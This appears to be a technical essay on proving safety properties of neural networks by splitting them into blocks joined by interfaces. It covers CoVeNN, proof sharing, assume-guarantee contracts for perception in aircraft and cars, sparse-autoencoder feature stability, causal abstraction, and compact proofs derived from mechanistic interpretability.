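Write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the first block of layers and g is the rest. Let X be the set of permitted inputs, Y the set of safe outputs and A a set of activations at the cut. The rule is:

if h(x) ∈ A for every x in X, and g(a) ∈ Y for every a in A, then f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

The set A is the interface. The rule holds because h maps every permitted input into A, and g maps everything in A to a safe output. A long network can be cut in several places, and each interface is then the guarantee of one block and the assumption of the next. The monitored region that Cheng and colleagues used for the driving network was such an interface, but they proved only the claim about g and relied on the monitor for the claim about h.

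Suppose a network has two blocks, each with 20 undecided ReLUs. Verifying the whole network at once could require checking up to 2^40 combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 1.1 trillion, while verifying the blocks separately would reduce that maximum to 2 · 2^20, or about 2.1 million.

The real saving may be much smaller, because the interface usually contains activations that h never produces, and these can leave more of g's neurons undecided. If ten more neurons in g become undecided, g alone has up to 2^30 combinations, and the saving falls from a factor of about 500,000 to about 1,000.

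### A box that proves too little

The |x1 − x2| network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, shows why the choice of interface matters. If we cut it after the hidden layer, the tightest box is 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1. This box contains (1, 1), so the second proof can show only that y ≤ 2.

The interface h1 + h2 ≤ 1 implies y ≤ 1. But y = h1 + h2, so proving this interface for the first block is the same task as proving the specification for the whole network, and cutting the network here saves no work.

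Adding h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 turns this interface into a triangle, which is still too large for some specifications. Suppose the rest of the network computes the smaller of the two neurons, h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2). The result is always 0, because for every input at least one of the neurons is 0. But the triangle contains (0.5, 0.5), so with this interface we can prove only that the result is at most 0.5. No convex interface gives a tighter bound, because the network produces both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any convex set containing these points also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

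Gopinath and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2019, when they used patterns of active and inactive neurons as interfaces for ACAS Xu. They proved one property in seven minutes with a pattern at the fifth hidden layer. The pattern they had learned was too weak for the second half of the proof, so they had to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

No single pattern worked for two other properties. Gopinath and colleagues first dealt with the activation patterns that known inputs produce in the first five layers, then divided the remaining inputs among separate jobs. For one property, the longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes, while Reluplex alone timed out after 12 hours. For the other, the longest job took 1 hour 30 minutes, while Reluplex alone took 5 hours. Part of the speedup comes from running jobs in parallel, since these times cover only the longest job.

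### CoVeNN

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate the choice of interface. Their tool, CoVeNN, runs on top of an existing verifier, and its main purpose is to save memory. On a graphics card with 24 GB, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle image classifiers with up to nine residual blocks, but both ran out of memory at twelve. (A residual block sends its input along two routes and adds the results.)

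CoVeNN works as follows:

1. It cuts the network into blocks, preferring cuts that few values cross, cuts late in the network, and blocks as large as the verifier can handle.
2. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron at each cut. These bounds hold for all permitted inputs, so they form a valid interface. If they are tight enough to prove the specification for the last block, CoVeNN stops.
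3. Otherwise, CoVeNN searches for inputs that make each neuron as small or as large as possible. The resulting intervals are narrower but unproven, because the search can miss the true extremes.
4. For the neurons with the widest intervals, CoVeNN proposes bounds between the proven ones and those from the search, and asks the verifier to prove them. If the verifier can prove only a weaker bound, CoVeNN uses that one.
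5. It checks the last block again, and repeats the process for up to four rounds.

In the paper's example, two neurons at the cut have proven ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, which are too wide to complete the proof. The search finds values from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4, and CoVeNN proposes ranges of −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove a lower bound of −3 for the first neuron, but it can prove −4. The proven ranges become −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, which are narrow enough for the verifier to complete the proof.

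CoVeNN is sound if the underlying verifier is sound, because it uses the search only to decide which bounds to try. It is not complete. It never reports a counterexample, and it returns "unknown" if it can't find a proof.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks for CIFAR-10 images, with 20 robustness questions for each network and a limit of one hour per question. Four were residual classifiers and three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For the autoencoders, the specification limits how far the reconstruction may differ from the original image. The table gives the number of questions each tool proved.

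| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN (NeuralSAT), no refinement | CoVeNN (NeuralSAT) | CoVeNN (α,β-CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
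| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total (of 140) | | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 | 59 |

With NeuralSAT as its verifier, CoVeNN verified 95 problems, while NeuralSAT alone verified 14. The published abstract describes this as "nearly 7 times more problems". The 95 comes from the best of several settings tried on the same problems, but even the worst setting verified 83. α,β-CROWN did worse on the autoencoders, partly because several of its optimisations do not support one of the autoencoders' layer types.

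Most of the gain comes from using less memory. The standalone verifiers often needed more than the card's 24 GB, while CoVeNN stayed within it. Duong and colleagues show the saving only in a chart, without exact numbers. The six-block classifier fitted in memory, so CoVeNN did not cut it and proved exactly as many properties as NeuralSAT. For the networks with 12 and 36 blocks, cutting accounts for the whole improvement, and refining the interfaces adds nothing.

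The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the exponential saving in the number of cases. Measuring that saving would require networks that a verifier can check both whole and in parts. The basic autoencoder comes closest. Of the 20 questions about it, NeuralSAT proved 3, and CoVeNN proved the other 17 by refining the interface. Refinement tightened the ranges of about 91 per cent of the neurons at the cut, by 31 per cent on average.

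CoVeNN used only three blocks, even for the classifier with 110 layers. Each cut between blocks replaces the true set of activations with a box, and a looser box at one cut makes the box at the next cut wider.

Each of CoVeNN's interfaces is a long list of numeric statements such as "neuron 4,071 lies between −0.2 and 1.3". A person could not tell from the list which images it describes, but CoVeNN's proofs don't depend on anyone understanding it. An interface made of features would have to be readable and still contain enough information for the next block's proof.

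The box also limits what an exact method can conclude. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses solvers that can hold only a limited number of binary variables, so it computes a sound box at a cut and applies the solver only to the layers after the cut. A proof still covers the whole network, but a violation may be spurious even if the solver is exact on those layers.

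### Using one interface for many questions

Composition saves more if one proof about g can be reused for many questions. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies this for robustness questions about the same image. The verifier first proves that every set of activations inside a box at layer k leads to the right answer. For each later question, it first computes bounds up to layer k. If they fall inside the stored box, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers.

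If the network has L layers and the stored box covers a share ρ of the questions, the speedup is

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where c is the cost of building and checking boxes, relative to verifying without them. In a seven-layer network with ρ = 0.8 and negligible c, a box after layer 2 makes verification 2.3 times as fast, and a box after layer 5 makes it 1.3 times as fast.

Boxes at later layers save less per question but cover more questions. Das and colleagues suggest that they cover more because later layers condense an image into its semantic features, so similar inputs produce similar activations. This is mildly encouraging for feature interfaces, but it also implies that they fit best at the layers where reuse saves the least per question.

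The gains were modest: with boxes at fixed layers, as in earlier work, results ranged from a speedup of 1.91 times to a slowdown of 14 per cent. A box that covers many questions leaves a neuron undecided if any one of them does, and the proof about g fails if too many neurons are undecided. The boxes worked best on networks trained to be verifiable and covered almost nothing on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that tests a sample of 200 questions to determine where to put boxes, or whether to use any. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy.

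### Contracts between a network and a vehicle

A network is usually one part of a larger machine, and the interface between the two often has a clear meaning because engineers chose what the network outputs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, use the example of a car approaching a traffic light. The car must stop within three seconds whenever the light is red. The proof has two contracts:

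- If the perception network reports red, the braking system stops the car within three seconds.
- If the light is red, the network reports red.

Standard tools for checking control software can check the braking system. The network's contract is harder to write because it has to describe a red light in pixels. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose grouping labelled images that lie close together and proving, for each group, that the network gives every image within some distance of the group's centre the same label as the centre.

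The guarantee for the car then holds only if the camera image falls inside one of the proven regions and every image in that region shows a red light. A verifier can't check the second condition, which rests on the labels people gave to nearby images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the traffic light only as an illustration, but they did prove such regions for ACAS Xu. They ran a network on about 2.7 million inputs, grouped the results and used Reluplex to check the groups. Of the 177 regions they proved, 125 are regions where the network always gives the expected advisory. In the other 52, the proof excludes only particular wrong advisories. Excluding particular errors can be enough for a contract, since misreading a green light as yellow is safe but misreading a red light as green is not. A proof about the aircraft based on these contracts would hold only while the inputs stayed inside the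 regions.

### Deriving the interface from the rest of the system

Those contracts start from what the network can guarantee, which may not be what the rest of the system needs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start instead from what the system needs and compute the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe.

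Their example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading so that a controller can steer it along a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide positions and headings into a few ranges and model the controller and the aircraft as a machine that moves between these states. At first, they let the network's estimates take any value. They then work backwards from the unsafe states, marking each state from which the aircraft would reach an unsafe one whatever the estimates were. The assumption rules out every estimate that could lead to a marked state.

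With three ranges for position and three for heading, the model has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges for position, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing this larger assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The assumption allows some mistakes. In one situation the paper analyses, when the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right, the network may also report that it is in the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight ahead. Both wrong estimates make the controller turn left, as the correct one does, so the mistakes do no harm. An interface only has to preserve the distinctions on which the next part's safety depends.

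Păsăreanu and colleagues don't prove that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption, which they consider infeasible. Instead, they use the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates it. Because the aircraft can't observe its true position, they compute a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. The guarantee holds if the model of the controller and the aircraft is accurate, the aircraft starts in the centre and points straight ahead, and stopping is safe. They also built a probabilistic model of the whole system, using error rates measured by running TaxiNet on sample images. In this model, the probability that the monitor has intervened approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

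If a verifier can handle the network, both halves can be proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language for writing the specification that connects the two. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets the specification, and a theorem prover, which checks mathematical arguments step by step, uses that result to show that the whole system is safe. In its main example, the paper proves that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe however long it runs. That conclusion depends on the network verifier being correct and on the mathematical model matching the device.

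### Replacing the perception network with probabilities

If nobody can prove the network's half, they can still measure how often the network errs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities. For each true state of the aircraft, the table gives the probability of each estimate, based on 11,108 images. The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 of these. TaxiNet recognised this in 4,748 of them (67.5 per cent), but reported a left heading in 30.4 per cent and a right heading in 2.1 per cent.

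A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This is fast because the table's size does not depend on the network's size, and one property over 30 steps takes less than 0.1 seconds. Allowing for the uncertainty in the measured frequencies takes much longer, and Păsăreanu and colleagues could not do this for more than four steps within two hours.

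The result is exact for the table, but the table describes the real system only if the images are an independent and representative sample of what the camera will see, and the conditions in which the camera operates do not change over time. The model also draws a new estimate independently at each step, so mistakes at successive steps are unrelated, given the aircraft's position.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least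 0.9:

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled table is ten times too pessimistic in bright light and much too optimistic in the dark. Its interface contains only the aircraft's position and heading, but the lighting also affects the estimates and persists from one step to the next.

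Watson and colleagues also have a rule for joining periods of different lighting. Suppose that, for each kind of period, if a condition on the aircraft's likely positions holds at the start, then the error probability is at most ε and the condition holds again at the end. If the condition holds at the start of the first period, then k periods in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.03 and ten periods, the bound is about 0.26. The condition serves as an interface between periods of time instead of between layers of the network. The bound assumes that the analysis covers every kind of lighting the aircraft meets.

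### What a feature interface has to contain

The position of an aircraft and the colour of a traffic light are easy to understand. A feature interface would let us make similar statements about a layer inside the network, even though nobody designed that layer's activations to mean anything. The rule for joining proofs would stay the same, but the features would have to meet its conditions.

The features must be able to express the facts that the second proof needs. For |x1 − x2|, the single feature d = h1 − h2 can replace the box only if the interface also includes a rule for recovering h1 and h2 from d. If the interface only bounds d between −1 and 1, it allows h1 = h2 = 5, where d is 0 and y is 10. The missing rule is h1 = ReLU(d) and h2 = ReLU(−d). With this rule, y = |d| ≤ 1 and the smaller neuron is always 0. The second fact can't be proved from any convex interface.

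A list of features for a trained network raises the same difficulty. "Wheels are present and ears are absent" may hold for activations that otherwise differ widely, and the head's output depends on all the differences. The interface must therefore also limit the residual, the part of the activations that the features don't capture. These limits have to be tight, because small errors add up over a wide layer. If the head's score has a weight of 0.1 on each of 512 neurons and the residual can change each neuron by 0.05, the score can change by 2.56, which may be more than the gap between the scores for "truck" and "car".

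The proof for the first block must also take less computation than a proof for the whole network. This is hard to achieve with the features in the previous sections, which come mostly from late layers. The encoder of ResNet18, for example, contains every layer but the last, so proving what it does is almost as hard as verifying the whole network. Splitting the network earlier would leave less to prove about the first block, but the features people care about may not be readable at that point.

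A slow encoder proof could be worthwhile if its result is reused for many predicates. Mangal and colleagues had 72 predicates for trucks alone, and one interface could work for all of them. Suppose it takes an hour to prove each predicate on the whole network, an hour to prove the interface, and ten seconds to check each predicate on the head. Proving the predicates separately would then take 72 hours, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes using the interface. This assumes that the encoder proof is possible and that the interface is tight enough for every predicate.

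### Paths around the interface

The rule requires g to depend on the input only through the activations at the cut. If information can reach the later layers by another route, the interface must cover that route.

Residual networks have skip connections, which carry values past some of the layers. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and let the output be 2x + b, where b = ReLU(1 − x) and a skip connection carries the term 2x. Suppose someone cuts the network at b, proves that b is at most 1 and ignores the skip connection. They would conclude that the output is at most 1, but at x = 1 it is 2. Bounding x and b separately is sound but proves only that the output is at most 3. Proving the exact bound of 2 requires the relation b = 1 − x.

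Skip connections are manageable if the network is cut in the right place. A residual block adds its two routes together at the end, so a cut between blocks captures everything that passes through. Duong and colleagues require the inputs of each CoVeNN block to form a complete cut of the network, so no skip connection can be left out. Features taken from only one route inside a block don't form a complete cut, and neither do features from a single layer of a network that feeds early layers directly into much later ones.

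Transformers make complete cuts very wide. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or image, and keeps a list of activations for each. Every layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. The lists for all tokens form a complete cut between two layers. With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 activations per token, this cut contains about 4.1 million numbers. Information can bypass an interface that limits only one token's features, because attention, which moves information between tokens, lets later layers read from all the others.

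Text generation adds another path because every layer can use stored results from earlier tokens when a language model produces a new one. An interface between one generated token and the next must therefore cover every layer's stored results as well as the text produced so far. Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN only on residual classifiers and autoencoders, so their results don't show whether numeric interfaces would stay tight enough across cuts like these.

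A network can always be cut between layers, but the parts may not correspond to tasks a person would recognise as separate. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) treats whether a trained network can be divided into modules that preserve its behaviour as an open question, and judges a division mainly by what happens near the boundary between two answers. Verifiers usually take the network as given and do not check whether it can be divided this way. This matters for a feature interface because if "wheels" and "ears" share most of their computation, a proof about one has to include most of the network that computes the other.

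## Whether a feature description is true to the network

A feature interface replaces thousands of activations with a short list of values and a limit on what the list leaves out. The case for using one in a proof rests on four premises:

- The features are stable objects, so another researcher who analysed the same network would find the same ones.
- They keep everything the later layers use, on every input in the region.
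- A rule that leads from one layer's features to the next takes less computation to check than the layers it replaces.
- The features people can name are the ones a proof needs.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A dictionary of features may be stable and still lose information, and checking an exact description may take as much computation as checking the network itself.

### Different features from the same data

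Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, once by the directions that detect the features and once by the directions that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and the cosine between the directions was at least 0.7 each time. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

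Dictionaries trained from different seeds shared fewer features when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than Top-K ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Many features that appeared under only one seed still had explanations that accurately predicted when they were active, so a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will appear again under another seed.

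Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a feature description is true to the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with far less data. But for one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. The paper also proves that the features converge as the data grow, but the theorem assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

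*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply. They trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. On average, a feature reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. Their test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only the directions that rebuild the activations. Removing unstable features did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones in the comparison.

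The unstable features from different runs also spanned largely the same subspace. Two runs can produce different axes for the same plane, in which case none of their individual features match. A verifier could still use the shared plane, because a limit on how far the activations extend within it doesn't depend on the axes.

A proof also doesn't require reproducible features. Once training ends, the feature map is a fixed formula, and the soundness condition either holds for it or doesn't, so two engineers with different dictionaries could both have valid proofs. Instability matters more for the specification, because a requirement that mentions "feature 17" refers to a feature from one training run, and an auditor who repeats the training may not find it.

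### Features that stay silent

Even a feature that looks clear can have gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short" in any spelling, carried the information about the first letter instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the starts-with-S component from the second feature's direction, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

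The sparsity penalty causes this effect, called feature absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both with strength 1. Two features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favours switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that adjusting the dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to remove it.

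In a specification, absorption leaves out a whole class of inputs. A proof about what happens "whenever the starts-with-S feature is active" doesn't cover "short", and a test set without that word won't reveal the gap. An engineer can widen the condition to "the S feature or the short feature is active", but has to find every feature that has absorbed part of the concept. Zhang and colleagues define detection, a weaker goal than an exact match, as some set of features being active together on all of a concept's examples, except perhaps a set of probability zero. A condition in a proof has to cover those exceptions too. Their theorems on exact matches show when suitable features can exist, but don't show that training finds them.

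Making the dictionary larger does not converge on a final list of features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. But many features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. A second autoencoder, trained on the first one's feature directions, split "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

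Leask and colleagues illustrate the cause with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six features, two of which are active for a blue square, or nine features, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours nine. With six features, a verifier can treat "blue" as one condition, but with nine it has to handle three cases, "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. For verification, that would be the size that makes the proof easiest.

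### What the features leave out

A proof needs a bound on the residual that holds for every input in the region, but autoencoder training minimises an average. Suppose one dictionary is off by 0.1 on every input, while another is exact on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 and off by 10 on the last. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but only the first supports a bound of 0.1.

The network that computes |x1 − x2| shows what the bound does. The single feature d = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1, was enough to prove y ≤ 1. Now suppose the first hidden neuron also responds to a quantity e that the feature map misses:

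- h1 = ReLU(d + e)
- h2 = ReLU(−d)
- y = h1 + h2

If |e| ≤ 0.1, the largest output is y = 1.1, at d = 1 and e = 0.1. The feature description is then enough to prove y ≤ 1.1 but not y ≤ 1. If nothing limits e, the description allows any output above 1, so no upper bound on y can be proved.

An engineer could use a verifier to find the largest residual in the region. The query has to include the dictionary's ReLUs, and also the encoder if the region is a set of images. A box of activations doesn't require the encoder, but the autoencoder may badly reconstruct combinations in the box that no image produces. The bound could then be too large to be useful.

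The alternative is to assume a bound on the residual and monitor whether it holds, as Cheng and colleagues did for the ranges of individual neurons in the driving network. The deployed system would run the dictionary on each input, measure the residual and raise a warning if it exceeded the bound.

A residual's size also doesn't determine its effect. If the head's score is w·h, a residual r changes the score by w·r, so a small residual along w may change the answer even though a large one perpendicular to w is harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues come closer to measuring this effect by testing how removing features affects the model's predictions. But they average over text, and an unstable feature is active on only about 0.18 per cent of tokens. A feature could matter greatly on those tokens and barely change the average, and the region a proof covers might consist entirely of such inputs.

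### How errors grow with depth

A proof that passes features through several blocks inherits the error of each one. Suppose each block adds an error of at most 0.01 and at most doubles the error it receives. The bound is 0.01 after one block, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After n blocks it is

0.01 × (2^n − 1),

which is 10.23 after ten blocks. The result depends mostly on the amplification. If each block passes on errors at their original size, the bound after ten blocks is 0.1. If each block halves them, the bound never reaches 0.02.

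Errors in a real network may partly cancel, and few of them point in the direction that a block amplifies most. But a verifier can use these properties only if it can prove them.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for descriptions in which the discarded details stay unimportant. They borrow the idea from renormalisation, a method in physics that replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one and tracks which quantities still matter. A quantity is called relevant if its influence grows as the description becomes coarser, and irrelevant if its influence shrinks. In the example, errors in irrelevant directions would have an amplification below 1, so a proof could cover them with a small fixed allowance.

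This view also makes the changing dictionaries less troubling. When a "scientist" feature splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger autoencoder, the new features may just represent the same information at a finer resolution. Greenspan and colleagues want the resolution of an explanation to match the finest structure the network has learned.

Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't bound the error of any trained network. Physical systems have a natural scale, such as distance, but they say the right scale for a network has yet to be discovered. They suggest several candidates, including the length of a text passage and the noise level in an image generator. They also acknowledge that the method might yield only diagnostics, which could warn an engineer about a bad description but couldn't replace a bound.

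### Testing a feature-level rule by intervention

A rule such as "wheels and metal mean truck" could be much shorter than the layers it replaces. Causal abstraction is a way to define when such a rule describes what the network does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into readable algorithms.

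The definition compares a network N with an algorithm A that has a few named variables. A map τ turns the network's activations into values of those variables, and a map ω turns each change I to the activations into a change to the variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if

τ(N run with change I) = A run with change ω(I)

for every permitted change. The two must therefore agree when someone alters a value partway through, as well as in normal operation. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version assigns each variable its own group of neurons. Because features often spread over many neurons, researchers usually apply an invertible alignment map to the layer first and look for the groups among the new coordinates.

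The test can compare the algorithm "compute d, then return |d|" with the original |x1 − x2| network. The input (0.9, 0.2) gives activations (0.7, 0), so d = 0.7. The input (0.1, 0.5) gives (0, 0.4), so d = −0.4. The test runs the first input but sets d to its value from the second. The algorithm then returns 0.4. In the network, a linear alignment map defines d as h1 − h2 and keeps the perpendicular quantity h1 + h2 at 0.7. The activations become (0.15, 0.55), and the network still outputs 0.7.

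The test fails even though h1 − h2 equals d on every input and the proof of y ≤ 1 is correct. The proof doesn't have to cover the activations (0.15, 0.55), because no input produces them. Causal abstraction is stricter than soundness because it does cover such activations. But it is also weaker in practice, because researchers test it on a sample of changes instead of proving it for a whole region.

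A nonlinear map with d and the smaller of h1 and h2 as its two coordinates passes the test. The smaller value is 0 on every input, so changing d to −0.4 gives the activations (0, 0.4) and the output 0.4, as the algorithm predicts.

But allowing any nonlinear map makes the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction, in the sense that researchers usually test, of every network that meets five conditions:

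- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because, under its conditions on the layers, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from its activations, run the algorithm itself, and produce new activations that make the network give the required answer. The network then passes the test even though the map is running the algorithm.

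Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With these maps, the models matched an algorithm for the task perfectly, even when they had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model. On a different task with a small network, one algorithm matched only about half the time even with a nonlinear map. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

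They see no principled way to decide how complex a feature map may be. Verification provides one, because the verifier must check the map too. Using a deep network as the map saves no computation, so the map and the rule together must take less computation to check than the layers they replace. This requirement excludes most of the trivial abstractions.

Simple maps can also fit features that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows this for linear maps, and even for rotations. In one example, the alignment map uses a direction at 45 degrees to both an inert neuron, which has no effect on the output, and an active direction, which does. If two inputs differ by 2 in the inert neuron and not at all along the active direction, swapping their values along the 45-degree direction changes the value along the active direction by 1. The output may then change, which makes the inert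 neuron's information seem to matter.

Linear maps may still be adequate for many networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks, but knew of none for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

### Proofs built from an explanation

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and the models average 99.92 per cent accuracy. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all, so they could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the true accuracy.

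They found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The proofs use this explanation to different degrees, and each gives a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs. The table shows some of the proofs, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of 2.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved (%) |
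|---|---|---|
| Nothing; runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.92 |
| The model's three separate paths | 34 million | 95.31 |
| Attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, with simplified matrices for attention and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0 |
| The same, with further shortcuts for both | 2 million | 28.3 |

The largest reduction in work comes from the fact that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated input they represent. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points.

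Part of that loss arises, as in interval arithmetic, because a quick proof takes the minimum of each of two terms separately even when both depend on the same number. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the shared part of one term into the other before taking the minima. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent in the table falls to 34.9 per cent.

Small errors without a known pattern were harder to handle. The matrix that determines attention is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, but it is a product of several smaller matrices. Gross and colleagues simplified each of these and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. Multiplying the matrices out would fix this, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work.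 Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might rely on arguments about typical errors, but this would give up the worst-case guarantee.

More accurate explanations gave better bounds. Among proofs of similar length that treated attention as a single pattern, bounds tended to be tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found the same for networks that learn the composition rule of a mathematical group, where its new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did.

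*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the idea to the ordinary neuron layers that Gross and colleagues' models lack. In networks that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed value, the hidden neurons approximately compute an integral, a sum over many small steps. The paper aims to bound the layer's behaviour from its weights instead of running it on every input. With 1,000 neurons, activations of length 100 and 10,000 inputs, running the layer on every input takes about a billion operations, and the target for computing the bound is on the order of 110,000.

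People wrote all these proofs by hand after first working out the algorithm. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several layers. This is close to the feature-level verification engineers would want, but the paper leaves constructing a formal proof for one part of its example to future work.

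### Circuits with guarantees

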